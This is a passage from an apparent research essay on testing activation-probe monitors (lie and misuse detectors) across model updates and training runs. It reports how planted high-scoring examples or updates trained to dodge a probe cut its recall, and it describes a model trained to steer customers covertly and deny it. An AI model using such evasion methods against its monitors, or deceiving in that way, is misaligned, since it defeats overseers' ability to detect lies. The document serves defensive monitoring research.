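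Recalibrating on unlabelled traffic is riskier, because the traffic contains some of the cases the probe is supposed to catch. The usual method sets the threshold to keep the share of flagged traffic constant. Shire and Kim tested a rise in harmful prompts from 1% to 5% of traffic between the two calibrations. On their main dataset, the probes then caught 21–23% of harmful prompts, down from 37–42% before the update. An honesty monitor would have the same problem if an update made the model lie more often, because the extra lies would raise the threshold.

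The supposedly honest set used to choose the threshold should be checked for lies. With 1,000 examples and a 1% false-positive target, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score, so ten undetected lies with very high scores could push it above every honest response. When Shire and Kim added ten high-scoring harmful prompts to such a set, the probes caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

Honest examples also can't show that a probe has stopped catching one type of lie. In another experiment, Shire and Kim trained model updates to hide one category of harmful prompt from a probe. For one of three categories, this worked in three of five training seeds without triggering the checks on AUROC or false positives. A small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category caught every such case. To run the same check on an honesty probe, the evaluator needs a few known lies of each type,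 elicited again from the updated model.

### Current practice at AI developers

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its findings informed the probes Google deployed. Because the probes look for misuse by users rather than dishonesty by the model, the labels on the prompts stay valid when the model changes.

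The team tested the probes on very long prompts, multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, and attacks that a language model had disguised in a story. They also used ordinary traffic from a Google product that was not in the training data. They set thresholds on data separate from the final tests, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A simple linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The probe they selected missed 3% of those attacks and 42% of the disguised ones.

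In a study of probes for Gemini, researchers trained each type of probe with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. This typically lowered test loss by 0.003 compared with the median seed, while the best probe design beat the simple linear probe by 0.039. Keeping the best seed makes sense for a monitor, but the seeds varied only the probe's training, not Gemini's. The distribution shifts in the main evaluation also changed only the prompts, not the monitored model, so the results don't show how well a frozen probe or its threshold would work on the next version of Gemini.

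Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to tracking a model during training, as it describes large-scale monitoring of internal activations on reinforcement learning transcripts. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary, an automated pipeline regularly sampled transcripts during post-training and tracked sparse-autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It flagged transcripts where a feature reached its 99th percentile, then grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour. This is a good way to find transcripts worth reading, but it doesn't measure what share of deceptive transcripts the features miss, or whether that share changes during training.

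### When nobody can repeat the pretraining

A developer who estimates a probe's recall from other models needs to know how much recall varies between them, even though the probe's average over models that will never exist is of little use to someone deploying one set of weights. The main obstacle to testing across training runs is that nobody will pretrain a frontier model ten times to evaluate a probe. Three substitutes each give part of the missing evidence.

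| Substitute | What varies | Tests it informs | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tunes of the deployed model | Fine-tuning seed or recipe | All four | Variation from pretraining |
| Families of small models | Pretraining seed | All four, for truth probes | Large models and strategic lies |
| Several probes on the deployed model | The probe's data and method | None directly, but disagreement is a warning for the same-examples test | Any second training run |

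Repeated fine-tunes are probably the most useful check. The evaluator can run them at the deployed model's size, plant a known lie in each copy, and measure recall with both frozen and refitted probes. However, all the copies share one pretraining run, so this check can't measure how much results vary between pretraining runs.

Small model families such as PolyPythias are the only practical way to vary the pretraining seed. The refit test gives the most informative results on them, because differences in coordinates alone may make a frozen probe fail from one run to another.

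Fitting several probes to the deployed model and comparing their outputs is the check that takes the least compute. The probes should differ in their instruction pairs and training data, since two logistic regressions fitted to nearly the same examples will be nearly the same probe. In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, for example, comparing the frozen and refitted probes would have shown that they disagreed on rivals, without any labels being needed.

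A monitor can send the transcripts on which its probes disagree to a slower reviewer. The Gemini team similarly passes uncertain cases from a single probe to a language model. Sending 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than using either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. Agreement between probes is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the probes could all be detecting obedience to instructions.

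### What to claim after testing one run

Gao distinguishes three claims about a probe, each needing stronger evidence than the one before. If a probe ranks new examples well, the information is readable in the activations. If it also beats a monitor that sees only the text available at the same moment, it adds predictive value. To claim that its alarms are reliable, an evaluator needs a threshold fixed in advance, a measured false-alarm rate, enough positive cases, and evidence that the test conditions match deployment. None of the four settings in Gao's audit met the standard for this third claim.

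After testing one training run, an evaluator could reasonably write, "On these weights, a probe built by this procedure caught 75% of lies of types A and B and flagged 1% of honest responses, at a threshold set in advance." The evidence doesn't support making the same claim about the architecture, the next release or a third type of lie. One success is statistically compatible with failure on up to 95% of the runs the recipe could produce.

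The claim should also name the conditions of the test. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, their probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-positive rate. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials, so a test with free customers alone would have missed the deception. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when serving free customers.

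Cooney and colleagues describe a weak hope that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among several, and a strong hope that they will support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a certain goal. A single run can support the weak hope.

For the strong hope, the evaluator needs to know the probe's recall on the deployed weights. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model's denial is a lie, and a probe with a 1% false-alarm rate doesn't flag the denial. If the probe catches 75% of such lies, the chance falls to 2.7%. If it catches 20%, the chance is still 8.2%. To bring the chance below 5%, the probe must catch more than 53% of these lies, and a test on another training run can only estimate how many it catches on the deployed weights.
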